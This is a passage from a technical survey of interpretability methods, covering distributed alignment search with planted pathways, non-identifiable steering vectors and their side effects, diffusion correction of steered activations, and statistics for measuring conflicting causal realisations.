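| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

DAS training rewards only the right output, so nothing in the objective favors the model's own mechanism over an easier route. Liu and Chen attribute the low shares for agreement in GPT-2 small to the strong natural signal there. These results also weaken the advice to search the residual stream, since all the interventions were made in it. A patch to the residual stream can still activate an unusual pathway in a later layer.

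Overshooting alone sometimes made patches succeed through an unused pathway. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the unmodified models and then, with visible pathways present, applied the resulting directions at 0.2 to 4 times the normal strength. In the two Pythia models, 39% to 63% of the successes on pronouns were pathway-dominated. A patch that uses a model's own mechanism at one strength may therefore use a different mechanism at another.

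They also tried a restricted form of DAS that could not use the 32 directions along which natural activations vary most, or the direction that ordinary DAS had found. If those directions contain all of the genuine signal, any success must come from something else. On pronouns with visible pathways, restricted DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, depending on the model, and 76% to 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated.

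Liu and Chen tested a remedy in GPT-2 small that penalises unusual activity in the later layers instead of at the site. On pronouns with visible pathways, the penalty reduced the share of DAS successes dominated by the pathway from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS had found another direction that worked through the model's own mechanism.

Restricted DAS made that mechanism largely unavailable. The penalty left fewer successes, but at least 92% of them were still pathway-dominated. Liu and Chen haven't tested the penalty on the larger models.

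### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied HPC to the same four models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspicious if its score exceeded 1, meaning that activity outside the normal ranges contributed more than a typical logit difference. For full patches, mean differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model on any task, and none were suspicious in Qwen2.5-7B.

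The results for restricted DAS were more mixed. When Liu and Chen excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the ordinary DAS direction in Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. They think it probably found more of the genuine signal, spread over many directions.

In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on agreement (about 32%) were suspicious, as were 10 of 71 on pronouns. Excluding the four main directions instead of one gave a similar result for agreement, 47 of 155, but excluding 32 directions gave only 2 of 55.

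In all the suspicious cases, a patch at the final token in layer 20 had pushed normally active neurons outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism. Later layers can also react to the clamping itself, which could make a patch seem more dependent on unusual activity than it was.

Low rates of suspicious successes are meaningful only if the test can detect the problem. When Liu and Chen ran the test on the models with planted pathways, using the same threshold, it detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes with visible pathways but at most 2.6% with in-range pathways. The 0.8% figure therefore provides almost no information about unusual combinations of individually normal neurons.

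Even the 80% to 94% applies only to pathways as strong as the planted ones. Suppose a patch gives the expected answer by a logit difference of 0.5, in a model where the typical difference is 4, and clamping reverses this to −0.5. The patch's success depends entirely on activity outside the normal ranges, but its score is only 0.25. The test also leaves out attention heads and earlier token positions, and in the two largest models it covers only every second MLP layer.

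The test would probably also miss the MLP direction in GPT-2 small. That patch makes the MLP write a signal that the S-Inhibition heads normally write, so later layers receive their usual kind of input. The unusual step happens inside the patched MLP, before the point where the test begins.

We also can't use the planted pathways to estimate how common hidden pathways are in ordinary models, because Liu and Chen chose how many to add, how strong to make them and how easily a patch could trigger them. The 81% to 100% figure for pronouns shows only what DAS tends to do when such a pathway exists.

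## Many steering vectors for one trait

Researchers usually report one steering vector for each trait, such as a "formality" vector that makes a model's answers more formal. But different example prompts, methods or layers generally produce different vectors. If all these vectors have the same effect, then making the model more formal has a determinate effect, and the only claim in doubt is that one particular vector is the model's representation of formality. If they have different effects, "make the model more formal" is an ambiguous manipulation.

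### Why different vectors can have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that experiments on a model's outputs can't single out one steering vector. Their argument starts from the fact that small changes to an activation $h$ have an approximately linear effect on the logits:

$$\ell(h + \alpha v) \approx \ell(h) + \alpha J v$$

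The matrix $J$, known as the Jacobian, gives the rate at which each logit changes with each number in the activation. If $n$ lies in the null space of $J$, so that $Jn = 0$, then for any number $\beta$,

$$J(v + \beta n) = Jv + \beta Jn = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + \beta n$ have the same effect on every logit. Suppose, for example, that an activation has three numbers, the model has two logits, and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

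The null space then consists of the multiples of $(1, 1, -1)$. The table compares four steering vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Steering vector | Cosine similarity with $v$ | Change in the two logits |
|---|---|---|
| $v = (2, 1, 0)$ | 1 | (2, 1) |
| $v - (1, 1, -1) = (1, 0, 1)$ | 0.63 | (2, 1) |
| $v - 2(1, 1, -1) = (0, -1, 2)$ | −0.20 | (2, 1) |
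| $v + (1, -2, 0) = (3, -1, 0)$ | 0.71 | (3, −1) |

The third vector points in a slightly different direction from $v$ but has exactly the same effect. The fourth adds a vector that is perpendicular to $v$ but outside the null space, which changes the effect.

The argument applies to a real model only if $J$ has a null space. $J$ always has one for an MLP's hidden units, but it need not for the residual stream, since a model has more logits than the activation has dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that many directions in the residual stream have almost no effect. $J$ also varies between prompts, so two vectors are equivalent on all prompts only if their difference lies in the null space of $J$ for every prompt.

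To estimate the size of the null space, they recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions along which these varied. They found 57 to 63 directions out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But later layers can still respond to a direction along which activations hardly vary, as the dormant directions in the previous section show. The count was also bound to be low, because 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 directions of variation in any model if each prompt supplies one activation.

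### Testing the equivalence

Venkatesh and Kurapath's main experiments steered the middle layers of the two models towards five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. To get each trait's steering vector, they averaged the difference in activations over 50 pairs of prompts, such as a request for a professional email and a request for a text to a friend. They then added a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector and scored the outputs on 100 new prompts with ready-made classifiers. The scores with and without the random vector differed by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, averaged over the five traits and ten random vectors for each. They treat any difference below 0.2 as negligible.

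They also extracted a second vector for each trait, the direction along which the activations varied most. Its cosine similarity with the first ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the two vectors' scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. The two sentiment vectors for Llama had a cosine of −0.54, and their scores differed by 0.19 standard deviations.

These differences are small. With 100 independent scores in each condition, chance would produce an average difference of about 0.11. But two interventions with almost no effect would also produce similar scores. A further change of 0.12 hardly matters if steering raises formality by two standard deviations, but it is more than half the effect if steering raises formality by only 0.2. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the scores at several steering strengths, including zero, and state that steering reliably works, but they give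 no number for its effect compared with no steering. The added vectors had length one, but we can't tell how large a change this was without knowing the length of the steering vectors.

The pair with a cosine of −0.54 shows why the missing number matters. Suppose the two vectors have the same length and only the component along the first affects sentiment. If the first raises the score by $s$, the second lowers it by $0.54s$, a difference of $1.54s$. An observed difference of 0.19 would then mean that $s$ is only about 0.12. So either the rest of the second vector offset the effect of its negative component along the first, which would be a striking case of equivalence, or neither vector had much effect.

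Random vectors are also an easy test, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random vector has almost no component along any particular direction that matters for a trait. In a small control experiment, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*) found that random directions changed trait scores by only about 0.007 points on a four-point scale, even at 7.5 times the usual steering strength. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) suggests another possible reason for the small effect, which is that later layers tend to move a disturbed activation back towards the ones the model normally produces. If so, a perturbation that has little effect at one strength could have a large effect at a higher one.

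#### Equal scores but different logits

Other outcomes may differ even if the classifier scores are the same. Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured how far the next-token logits moved, this time giving the added vector the same length as the steering vector. The table shows the Euclidean distance between the logits before and after each change.

| Trait | Qwen, steering | Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector | Llama, steering | Llama, adding a perpendicular vector |
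|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

The added vectors moved the logits about as far as steering did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. Vectors in the null space would hardly move the logits. Some of this distance could come from shifting all the logits by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities, but the same is true for steering.

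Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which adding a perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the logits 27% to 53% less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. They take this as evidence of equivalence. But replacing the steering vector also removes its own effect. If that effect and the random vector's effect are unrelated, their sizes combine like the short sides of a right triangle. For formality in Qwen, the predicted distance is $\sqrt{43.7^2 + 40.9^2} \approx 59.9$, and the measured distance was 57.8. If an added vector moved the logits as far as steering does, the ratio of its change to the change from replacement would be $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The ratios in Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73, so this result doesn't require a null space.

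The classifier scores also differed more in another of their experiments. On prompts similar to those used to extract the vectors, adding a perpendicular vector changed the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the larger changes to the greater variance of these scores. But greater variance would make a given change in the average score smaller when measured in standard deviations.

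The null-space argument is sound wherever a null space exists. The experiments support a weaker claim, that random perpendicular vectors usually have little effect on the score for the intended trait. As with total cholesterol, an intervention's effect can be determinate for one outcome but not for another, and here its effect on the logits is indeterminate.

### Vectors from different prompts

The vectors that researchers use for a trait differ because they come from different examples or methods. Comparing them is therefore a better test of ambiguity than comparing vectors that differ at random.

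In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven types of training prompt on 36 datasets, each about a different behaviour. Every test question has one answer that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't. In a dataset about accepting changes to one's goals, the matching answer might be "Yes, I consent to the change." The training prompts differed in whether they included an answer, began with an instruction, or began with five worked examples. Braun and colleagues trained each vector on 250 samples, added it at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, and measured how the logit difference between the two answers changed on 500 test questions.

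Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Their average effects were still similar, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one type of prompt were generally easy to steer with the others. On average across the datasets, every type of prompt increased the preference for the matching answer.

The averages don't show how many test questions shifted away from the intended behaviour. The share was 29% to 43%, depending on the type of prompt, and ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. These shifts are a sign of ambiguity only if two vectors have different effects on the same question.

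In Braun and colleagues' tests, the vector made from one type of prompt moved the model away from the behaviour on 43% of questions, and the vector from another type did so on 29%. Assuming they tested both vectors on the same questions, the two had opposite effects on at least 14% of them, and on as many as 72% if no question was reversed by both. Differences in the vectors' lengths can't easily explain opposite effects, although some of these effects may have been too small to change the model's answer.

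On the six datasets that were hardest to steer, even the average effect was negative for some types of prompt. This ambiguity is more serious because a researcher's choice of training prompts could determine whether steering appears to promote or suppress a behaviour.

Braun and colleagues found that the training data can partly predict these problems. For each example, they took the difference in activations between the matching and non-matching answers and compared its direction with that of the steering vector, which is the average of these differences. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. The average was a poor summary of scattered differences. In a longer version of the work, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction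 doesn't approximate the model's representation of the behaviour well. A researcher can calculate how similar the directions are before steering, but this is a statistical predictor and doesn't guarantee that two vectors will agree on a particular question.

### The same target with different side effects

Vectors can also have much the same effect on the intended trait but differ in what else they change. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a refusal vector from each of 11 sets of examples, covering different kinds of refusal. Most pairs had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular. Steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing requests the model should refuse and refusing harmless ones, but the style of refusal varied. Specifying only "more refusal" therefore roughly determined how often the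 model refused, but not what it wrote when it did.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharper conflict, from a comparison of five steering methods on three models and 18 datasets. One target was extrinsic hallucination, meaning factual claims that neither the prompt nor the training data supports. Two methods improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on this target by roughly 50% over the unsteered model. One was contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages differences between activations on multiple-choice answers. The other uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which activations from contrasting examples vary most. PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, in which the model contradicts the text it was given, but CAA increased it.

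Two ways of reducing one kind of hallucination had opposite effects on another in the same model. Differences other than the vectors' directions may also have contributed. The PCA method changed every token position, while CAA changed only those after the user's instruction, and Siu and colleagues chose the layer and strength separately for each method. They consider several explanations for the differences between methods, but their data can't show which are right.

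The choice of layer and strength can matter a great deal even with a fixed method. Siu and colleagues normally rejected any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. When they dropped this filter and chose whatever worked best on the target, side effects often more than doubled. They measured side effects as the typical change in score on all datasets outside the target category. Effects on the target often became stronger too, so the comparison doesn't show how much side effects would differ between two settings with the same effect on the target.

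Ong and colleagues measured side effects in more detail, although with only one vector per behaviour. They steered two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B towards each of about 50 behaviours, using 96 prompts, five strengths and four samples at each strength. Another language model scored every output for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25 points. They limited the strength of each vector to avoid degenerate text, so degenerate text alone does not explain these side effects.

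This experiment used one vector per behaviour, so it can't measure how often two vectors for the same behaviour conflict. But it found that cosine similarity between vectors predicted side effects poorly, explaining at most 19% of the variation across pairs of behaviours. It could not have explained all the variation, because cosine similarity is symmetric and the side effects often are not. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

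### Strength and fluency

Researchers often increase a vector's strength when it has too little effect, but at high strengths the text becomes repetitive or incoherent. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this as a gradual loss of validity as the activation moves away from the natural distribution. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered activation almost never exactly equals one that some prompt produces. The same would be true after a tiny random change, since prompts are countable and activations fill a continuous space. The effect of steering depends on how far the activation moves and in what direction.

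Two interventions can also start and end at the same activations but produce different outputs at intermediate settings, because they follow different paths. Steering normally moves an activation along a straight line, but natural activations for a gradually changing quantity may lie on a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compared the two paths and found that following the curve kept the model's predictions much closer to the intended distribution. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found similar results in four settings, where outputs changed in a smoother and more orderly way along the curve.

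#### Returning steered activations to the natural distribution

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, correct steered activations without specifying a curve in advance. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of model often used to generate images, on one billion residual-stream activations from ordinary web text. It learns to remove noise from activations, and so learns what natural activations look like. To apply it, they first add the steering vector as usual and rescale the result to get $z$. They then mix in random noise $\varepsilon$,

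$$z_{\text{noisy}} = (1 - t)\,z + t\,\varepsilon, \qquad t = 0.5$$

and have the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 small steps. The noise blurs the unnatural details of the activation, and the diffusion model replaces them with more typical ones. If $t$ is larger, the correction is stronger but more of the original information is lost.

Luo and colleagues tested this correction on sentiment, sparse autoencoder features, and three personality traits. In each case, it made the trait stronger at the same level of fluency. It helped most when the steering vector was longer than a typical activation.

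In one sentiment test, ordinary steering made Llama 8B continue the words "as a young child" by repeating "I was a very good student". With the correction and a higher strength, it wrote a normal sentence about being fascinated by a story. Both settings had the same average fluency score, but that score was based on how predictable the text was, and repetition is easy to predict. The correction may have helped more than the score indicates, but it doesn't prevent extreme steering from damaging fluency. When Luo and colleagues compared the two methods on an "evil" trait at a matched fluency of only 34 out of 100, some of the corrected text was still incoherent.

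The diffusion model's samples also don't perfectly match natural activations. On a measure that compares the averages and spread of two sets of activations, its samples for Llama 8B were 5.93 from real activations, while two sets of real activations were 2.60 apart. The model treats each token position separately, so it can't correct activations that look natural at each position but are unnatural in combination.

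The correction matters for ambiguity mainly because the same vector at the same strength has different effects with and without it. Luo and colleagues didn't test whether the correction makes different vectors for one trait agree or reduces side effects on other traits. A corrected activation could still work through an unusual pathway in a later layer.

### Control and explanation

Someone who wants to control a model can avoid much of this ambiguity by specifying the intervention exactly. "Add this vector at layer 13 with a strength of 1, at every token" leaves no choice of realisation. If several vectors work equally well, the user can pick the one with the fewest side effects. Finding it requires measuring the outcomes the user cares about, and repeating the tests after any change to the vector, layer or strength. Predictions can help the user decide what to test. Ong and colleagues predicted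 side effects from unsteered text. For the 10% of effects they predicted to be largest, they got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

Someone who wants to explain the model needs to know which vector it uses to represent a trait. In the small matrix example, no test of the output can show this, because $(2, 1, 0)$, $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, -1, 2)$ all have the same effect. But researchers can also look at the activations. If prompts with and without the trait differ along $(1, 0, 1)$ and not along the other two, that is a reason to prefer $(1, 0, 1)$. Venkatesh and Kurapath allow researchers to observe activations, but define two vectors as equivalent solely by their effect on the output. Their argument therefore limits what steering alone can establish, and leaves open what it can establish together with evidence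 about natural activations.

Conflicting effects are a bigger problem for explaining a model than for steering it. In Llama 3.1 8B, reducing extrinsic hallucination with PCA also reduces intrinsic hallucination, but reducing it with CAA increases intrinsic hallucination. A user who wants less of both can choose PCA and ignore the conflict, while a researcher who asks how reducing extrinsic hallucination affects intrinsic hallucination has no single answer to report.

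## Measuring how often realisations conflict

The hallucination results for Llama 3.1 8B show that realisations can conflict, but not whether conflicts are common. How common they are depends on four choices: the coarse-grained variable and its abstraction map, the allowed realisations and how often each occurs, the outcome, and how large a difference counts as a conflict.

Whether realisations conflict can depend entirely on which ones are allowed. In an example from *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026), a researcher lowers the average of two units by 1, either by lowering both by 1 or by lowering only one of them by 2. If only equal shifts to both units are allowed, the effect is always 1. If any change is allowed, the effect has a unique value only when the two units are equally influential. Otherwise, lowering only one unit has an effect above 1, and lowering only the other has an effect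 the same distance below 1.

For subject-verb agreement, a researcher could classify the head's output in pythia-1b with a given linear classifier, then patch in whole outputs from plural donors drawn equally from 20 sentence templates. They could measure how far each patch moves the logit difference towards "are", and count a move of more than 0.1 away from "are" as a conflict.

### Three measures

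Suppose five plural donors, patched into the same singular prompt, move the logit difference towards "are" by 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4 and 1.9. The mean is 1.5, but no donor has an effect close to that.

One measure of conflict is the share of realisations whose effect has the wrong sign, here one in five. Another is the range, which is 2.6. The third is the variance between realisations:

$$s^2 = \frac{0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.7^2 + (-1.9)^2 + 0.4^2}{5 - 1} = 1.15$$

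The share with the wrong sign is the easiest to interpret, but without a threshold it treats an effect of −0.01 like one of −4. The range shows the largest disagreement between realisations, but it never shrinks as a researcher tries more of them, so it isn't comparable between studies of different sizes. The variance uses all the data but ignores sign. Effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are all positive, but their variance is 2.5, more than twice as large as in the example.

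Some of the variance may be measurement noise. For a fixed prompt and patch, the only noise in the logits is rounding error. Kadu and colleagues measured it by rerunning their patches in reverse order and in batches of 7 instead of 16, and it mattered only for effects of around 0.0002 logits. Noise is larger when each effect is an average over sampled texts or prompts, as in most steering experiments. If each average has a standard error, one can subtract the mean squared standard error:

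$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{between}} = s^2 - \overline{\text{SE}^2}$$

If every donor's effect has a standard error of 0.3, subtracting the noise variance lowers the example's variance only from 1.15 to 1.06. But the four donors with positive effects have a variance of 0.03, and noise alone would produce about 0.09, so there is no evidence that those four differ from one another.

*Compared to What?* (2026) judges whether changing one fact in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, has a large effect by comparing it with the effect of harmless rewording. In patching, the equivalent is to copy an activation from another singular donor into the singular prompt. This should not change the verb, so any shift comes from the other information in the patch. The typical size of that shift is a sensible threshold for a conflict.

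A researcher testing many prompts can measure conflict by picking a prompt and two donors at random and recording whether the donors' effects have opposite signs. In the example, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree. The expected rate of disagreement doesn't depend on the number of donors. This makes it a better measure than the share of prompts with at least one failure, which rises as donors are added. If each patch independently had a 10% chance of failing, that share would be 65% with ten donors.

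### How many realisations to try

If a share $p$ of realisations conflict with the expected effect, the probability that $n$ independent draws include at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| Share that conflict | Chance that 30 draws find one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.96 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.26 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 2,995 |

Thirty draws are enough to find a common conflict but will usually miss a rare one. If all 30 agree, the 95% upper limit on the share that conflict is still 9.5%. The five donors in the example give very little information about frequency, since one failure in five is compatible with any share from 0.5% to 72%.

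These are numbers of realisations, not patches. Patching ten donors into 100 prompts takes 1,000 patches but tests only ten donors.

Donors also provide less evidence if they resemble each other. "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys to the drawer" will probably produce similar activations, so if one has the expected effect, the other is likely to have it too. The usual correction divides the number of observations by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average number of observations in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation within groups. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to test prompts that share templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 300 donors from 12 templates count as about 88 independent ones, and the chance of finding a 1% conflict falls from 95% to about 59%. These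 figures are rough, because the correction was designed for the variance of an average.

In the extreme case where all donors from one template behave identically, each template counts as a single observation, so 300 donors from 12 templates give only 12 observations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same point about groups of related test questions. With so few groups, the usual methods for calculating uncertainty can also fail. In simulations with small grouped samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

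Duplicates can be hard to notice. Kadu and colleagues set aside some donors to test conclusions drawn from the others, but in 72 of 185 runs, one of these donors produced the same patched states as a donor they had already used.

### Searching for patches that work

This arithmetic assumes random draws, but many patches in the literature come from a search. Suppose that half of the directions that could switch a classifier from "singular" to "plural" make the model prefer "are", and the other half leave "is" in place. DAS searches for a direction that produces "are", so it will normally return one from the first half. Ten runs from different starting points would give ten successes, even if only 1% of the directions worked. The success rate of an optimised patch therefore can't be used to estimate how many realisations agree, because it measures how well the search went.

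Choosing the best of several layers or circuits after seeing the results creates a similar problem. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, warns that ordinary confidence intervals are too optimistic after such selection. A simple correction for $K$ candidates is to divide the permitted error probability by $K$. This accounts for the possibility that a candidate scored well by chance, but the selected patches are still not a random sample of realisations.

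A search for conflicts is biased in the other direction. It is a good way to prove that conflicts exist, but the share it finds will be too high. Asiaee's method corrects for this by giving each result a weight, the probability of the intervention under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the search:

$$w = \frac{\Pi(I)}{q(I)}, \qquad q = (1-\alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde q$$

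Here $\Pi$ is the distribution of interest, $\tilde q$ concentrates on suspected failures, and $\alpha$ is the share of draws devoted to them. Suppose one unusual type of donor makes up 1% of $\Pi$, and a researcher devotes 30% of draws to that type. Of 1,000 draws, about 307 will be of that type, each with a weight of about 0.033. If all of them conflict, their weights add up to 10, which is the correct 1% of 1,000.

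In Asiaee's own tests, a search directed towards earlier failures typically needed 118 interventions to show that a poor explanation was accurate less than 70% of the time, while purely random sampling needed 88. The explanation failed on about 45% of interventions, so random sampling found failures easily. A directed search is more useful when conflicts are rare and the researcher has a good idea of where to look.

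### Guarantees for an average

Asiaee treats every score of this kind, including interchange intervention accuracy, as an estimate of an average over two stated distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions. If the score always lies between 0 and 1 and the researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, then with 95% confidence the true average is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

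of the measured one. For 100 tests, this is 0.14.

Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the results look convincing, which invalidates this interval. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which remain valid however often researchers check. The simplest version widens the margin to 0.26 for 100 tests. Another version adapts to how much the scores vary, and in the experiments it needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests to reach the same conclusion.

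One experiment shows how much the choice of interventions matters. Asiaee took a network that classifies handwritten digits and made smaller versions by reducing one layer from 512 units to 256. Each test replaced the values of some of the remaining units with their values from a different image, in both the original and the smaller network. The score is the share of tests in which the two networks gave the same answer.

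| How the layer was reduced | Each unit swapped with probability 0.1 | Each unit swapped with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units with learned maps | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

All these tests fit the description "copy some units from another image", but the smaller networks look faithful at one swapping rate and unfaithful at the other. A narrow confidence interval around either figure would not have shown that the result depends on the swapping rate. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions.

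Asiaee restored circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small on corrupted prompts and measured how much of the normal preference for the right name returned. The averages were between 95.9% and 97.2%. The score counts any negative recovery as 0, so a patch that pushes the model towards the wrong name gets the same score as one that does nothing. To measure conflicts with this method, one could score each pair of realisations as 1 if their effects have opposite signs and 0 otherwise. The guarantees would then apply to the frequency of conflict.

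### The Causal Abstraction Error

Ordinary patching tests only realisations that donor prompts supply. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, propose a measure that draws realisations from the abstraction map instead. The preimage of a high-level value under $\tau$ is the set of all low-level states that $\tau$ translates into that value. Their Causal Abstraction Error (CAE) works as follows:

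1. Choose one or more high-level variables at random, and a random value for each. This is the high-level intervention $j$.
2. Draw a low-level state from the preimage of each chosen value. This gives a realisation $i$.
3. In some of the tests, also perturb the unmapped variables, the low-level variables that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
4. Run both models, translate the low-level result with $\tau$, and measure the distance $d$ between the two results.

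With $L$ for the detailed model, $H$ for the high-level one and $u$ for the background conditions, the error is the average distance:

$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_{j}\;\mathbb{E}_{i \sim P(i \mid j)}\;\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\,d\big(H_j(u),\; \tau(L_i(u))\big)\Big]$$

A second version of the measure samples low-level states directly and translates them into high-level states. Both versions are zero for the same explanations, but they can otherwise differ.

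In the cholesterol example, suppose the high-level model correctly predicts the probability of heart disease when total cholesterol is Low or High, and predicts 0.45 when it is Medium. The preimage of Medium contains two combinations of HDL and LDL, for which the probabilities of heart disease are 0.8 and 0.1, so the prediction is off by 0.35 either way. The worst-case error is therefore 0.35, but the average over the three cholesterol levels is about 0.12. Méloux and colleagues want a good measure to give valid explanations at most 0.10 and invalid ones at least 0.15, so the average error would fall in between, even though one drug leads to eight times the risk of the other.

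#### Ten simulated systems

Méloux and colleagues tested CAE and more than thirty other measures on ten systems with accepted high-level explanations. The systems are a gas, a population of predators and prey, heat flow in one and two dimensions, a magnet, a gene network, a logic circuit, a transistor circuit, the 6502 processor used in early home computers, and a small transformer. For each system, they made invalid explanations, for example by reversing a rule. CAE distinguished valid from invalid explanations on every system, while measures based only on observation, such as how well an explanation predicts normal behaviour, were unreliable.

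These results are encouraging, but few of them concern conflicting realisations. For the gas, the predators and prey, the magnet and the processor, $\tau$ leaves the values unchanged, so each high-level value has only one realisation. The gene network is a better test because its high-level signal is "off" at both level 0 and level 1. The test of unmapped variables is even more limited, because Méloux and colleagues say that only the logic circuit and the gene network have any, and elsewhere they describe the logic circuit as having none.

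The transformer is the case closest to a language model, but it didn't learn from data. A compiler called Tracr set its weights to carry out a short program that ranks the tokens in a three-token sequence. The high-level variables are the input tokens and the output ranks, so this test doesn't involve a coarse-grained variable inside the network.

#### Six controlled failures

Méloux and colleagues also built six pairs of small models in which the invalid explanation is hard to tell from the valid one by observation.

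| What the invalid explanation gets wrong | Interchange intervention accuracy | CAE without perturbing unmapped variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Omits a resource that changes the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| 2. Omits a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| 3. Has the wrong formula for an intermediate variable, and corrects for it later | Missed | Detected | Detected |
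| 4. Says that $x$ affects $y$ through $m$, when it does so directly | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| 5. Is wrong about a value of $m$ that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| 6. Says that $x$ affects $y$ directly, when it does so through $m$ | Missed | Detected | Detected |

The second failure is the closest to an ambiguous manipulation. According to the explanation, the output $y$ copies $m$, but $y$ is also on whenever two unmapped variables, $a$ and $b$, differ. Setting $m$ to "off" therefore turns $y$ off if $a$ and $b$ are equal but leaves it on if they differ. They are always equal on ordinary inputs, so only a test that perturbs them can find the conflict.

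In the third failure, the system computes $m = 2x$ and then $z = m + 3$, while the explanation has $m = 3x$ and $z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$. Copying $m$ from a run with $x = 1$ gives $z = 5$ in both models, although $m$ is 2 in the system and 3 in the explanation. Interchange intervention accuracy compares only the outputs, so it doesn't detect the mistake. Setting $m$ to 3 in both models does, because $z$ is then 6 in the system and 5 in the explanation.

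The last two results for interchange intervention accuracy are surprising. If the patched values come from ordinary runs, as they usually do in language models, the method should miss the fifth failure, because no ordinary run produces the relevant value. It should catch the sixth, because copying $m$ changes $y$ in the system but not in the explanation. Its score would still be two out of six, but which failures it catches seems to depend on the implementation.

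#### Applying the error to a language model

For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect an invalid explanation, but most of the invalid explanations were wrong often. In a further experiment with Tracr, the explanation was wrong only when the first token was the smallest in the sequence, which happens in one of every $\ell$ sequences of length $\ell$. A 95% chance of detection then required about $2.5\ell$ interventions, regardless of the transformer's size. By the same rule, an error that appears once in 100 interventions would take about 250 to detect, close to the 299 in the earlier table.

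In a language model, if a linear classifier defines "plural", the preimage of "plural" is half of the activation space. That region is unbounded, so a researcher can't sample from it uniformly and has to choose another distribution. Most choices would produce activations far from the natural distribution. The explanation "the verb takes the number of the subject" also leaves nearly all of the model unmapped, and adding noise to the unmapped components would damage the output whether or not the explanation was right. A researcher could instead replace their values with values from different prompts.

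Méloux and colleagues also judged each invalid explanation by comparing its scores with those of a valid explanation of the same system, but no valid explanation of a large language model is known. CAE also takes $\tau$ as given, so someone could still design a complicated map that passes, which is the problem Sutter and colleagues raised.

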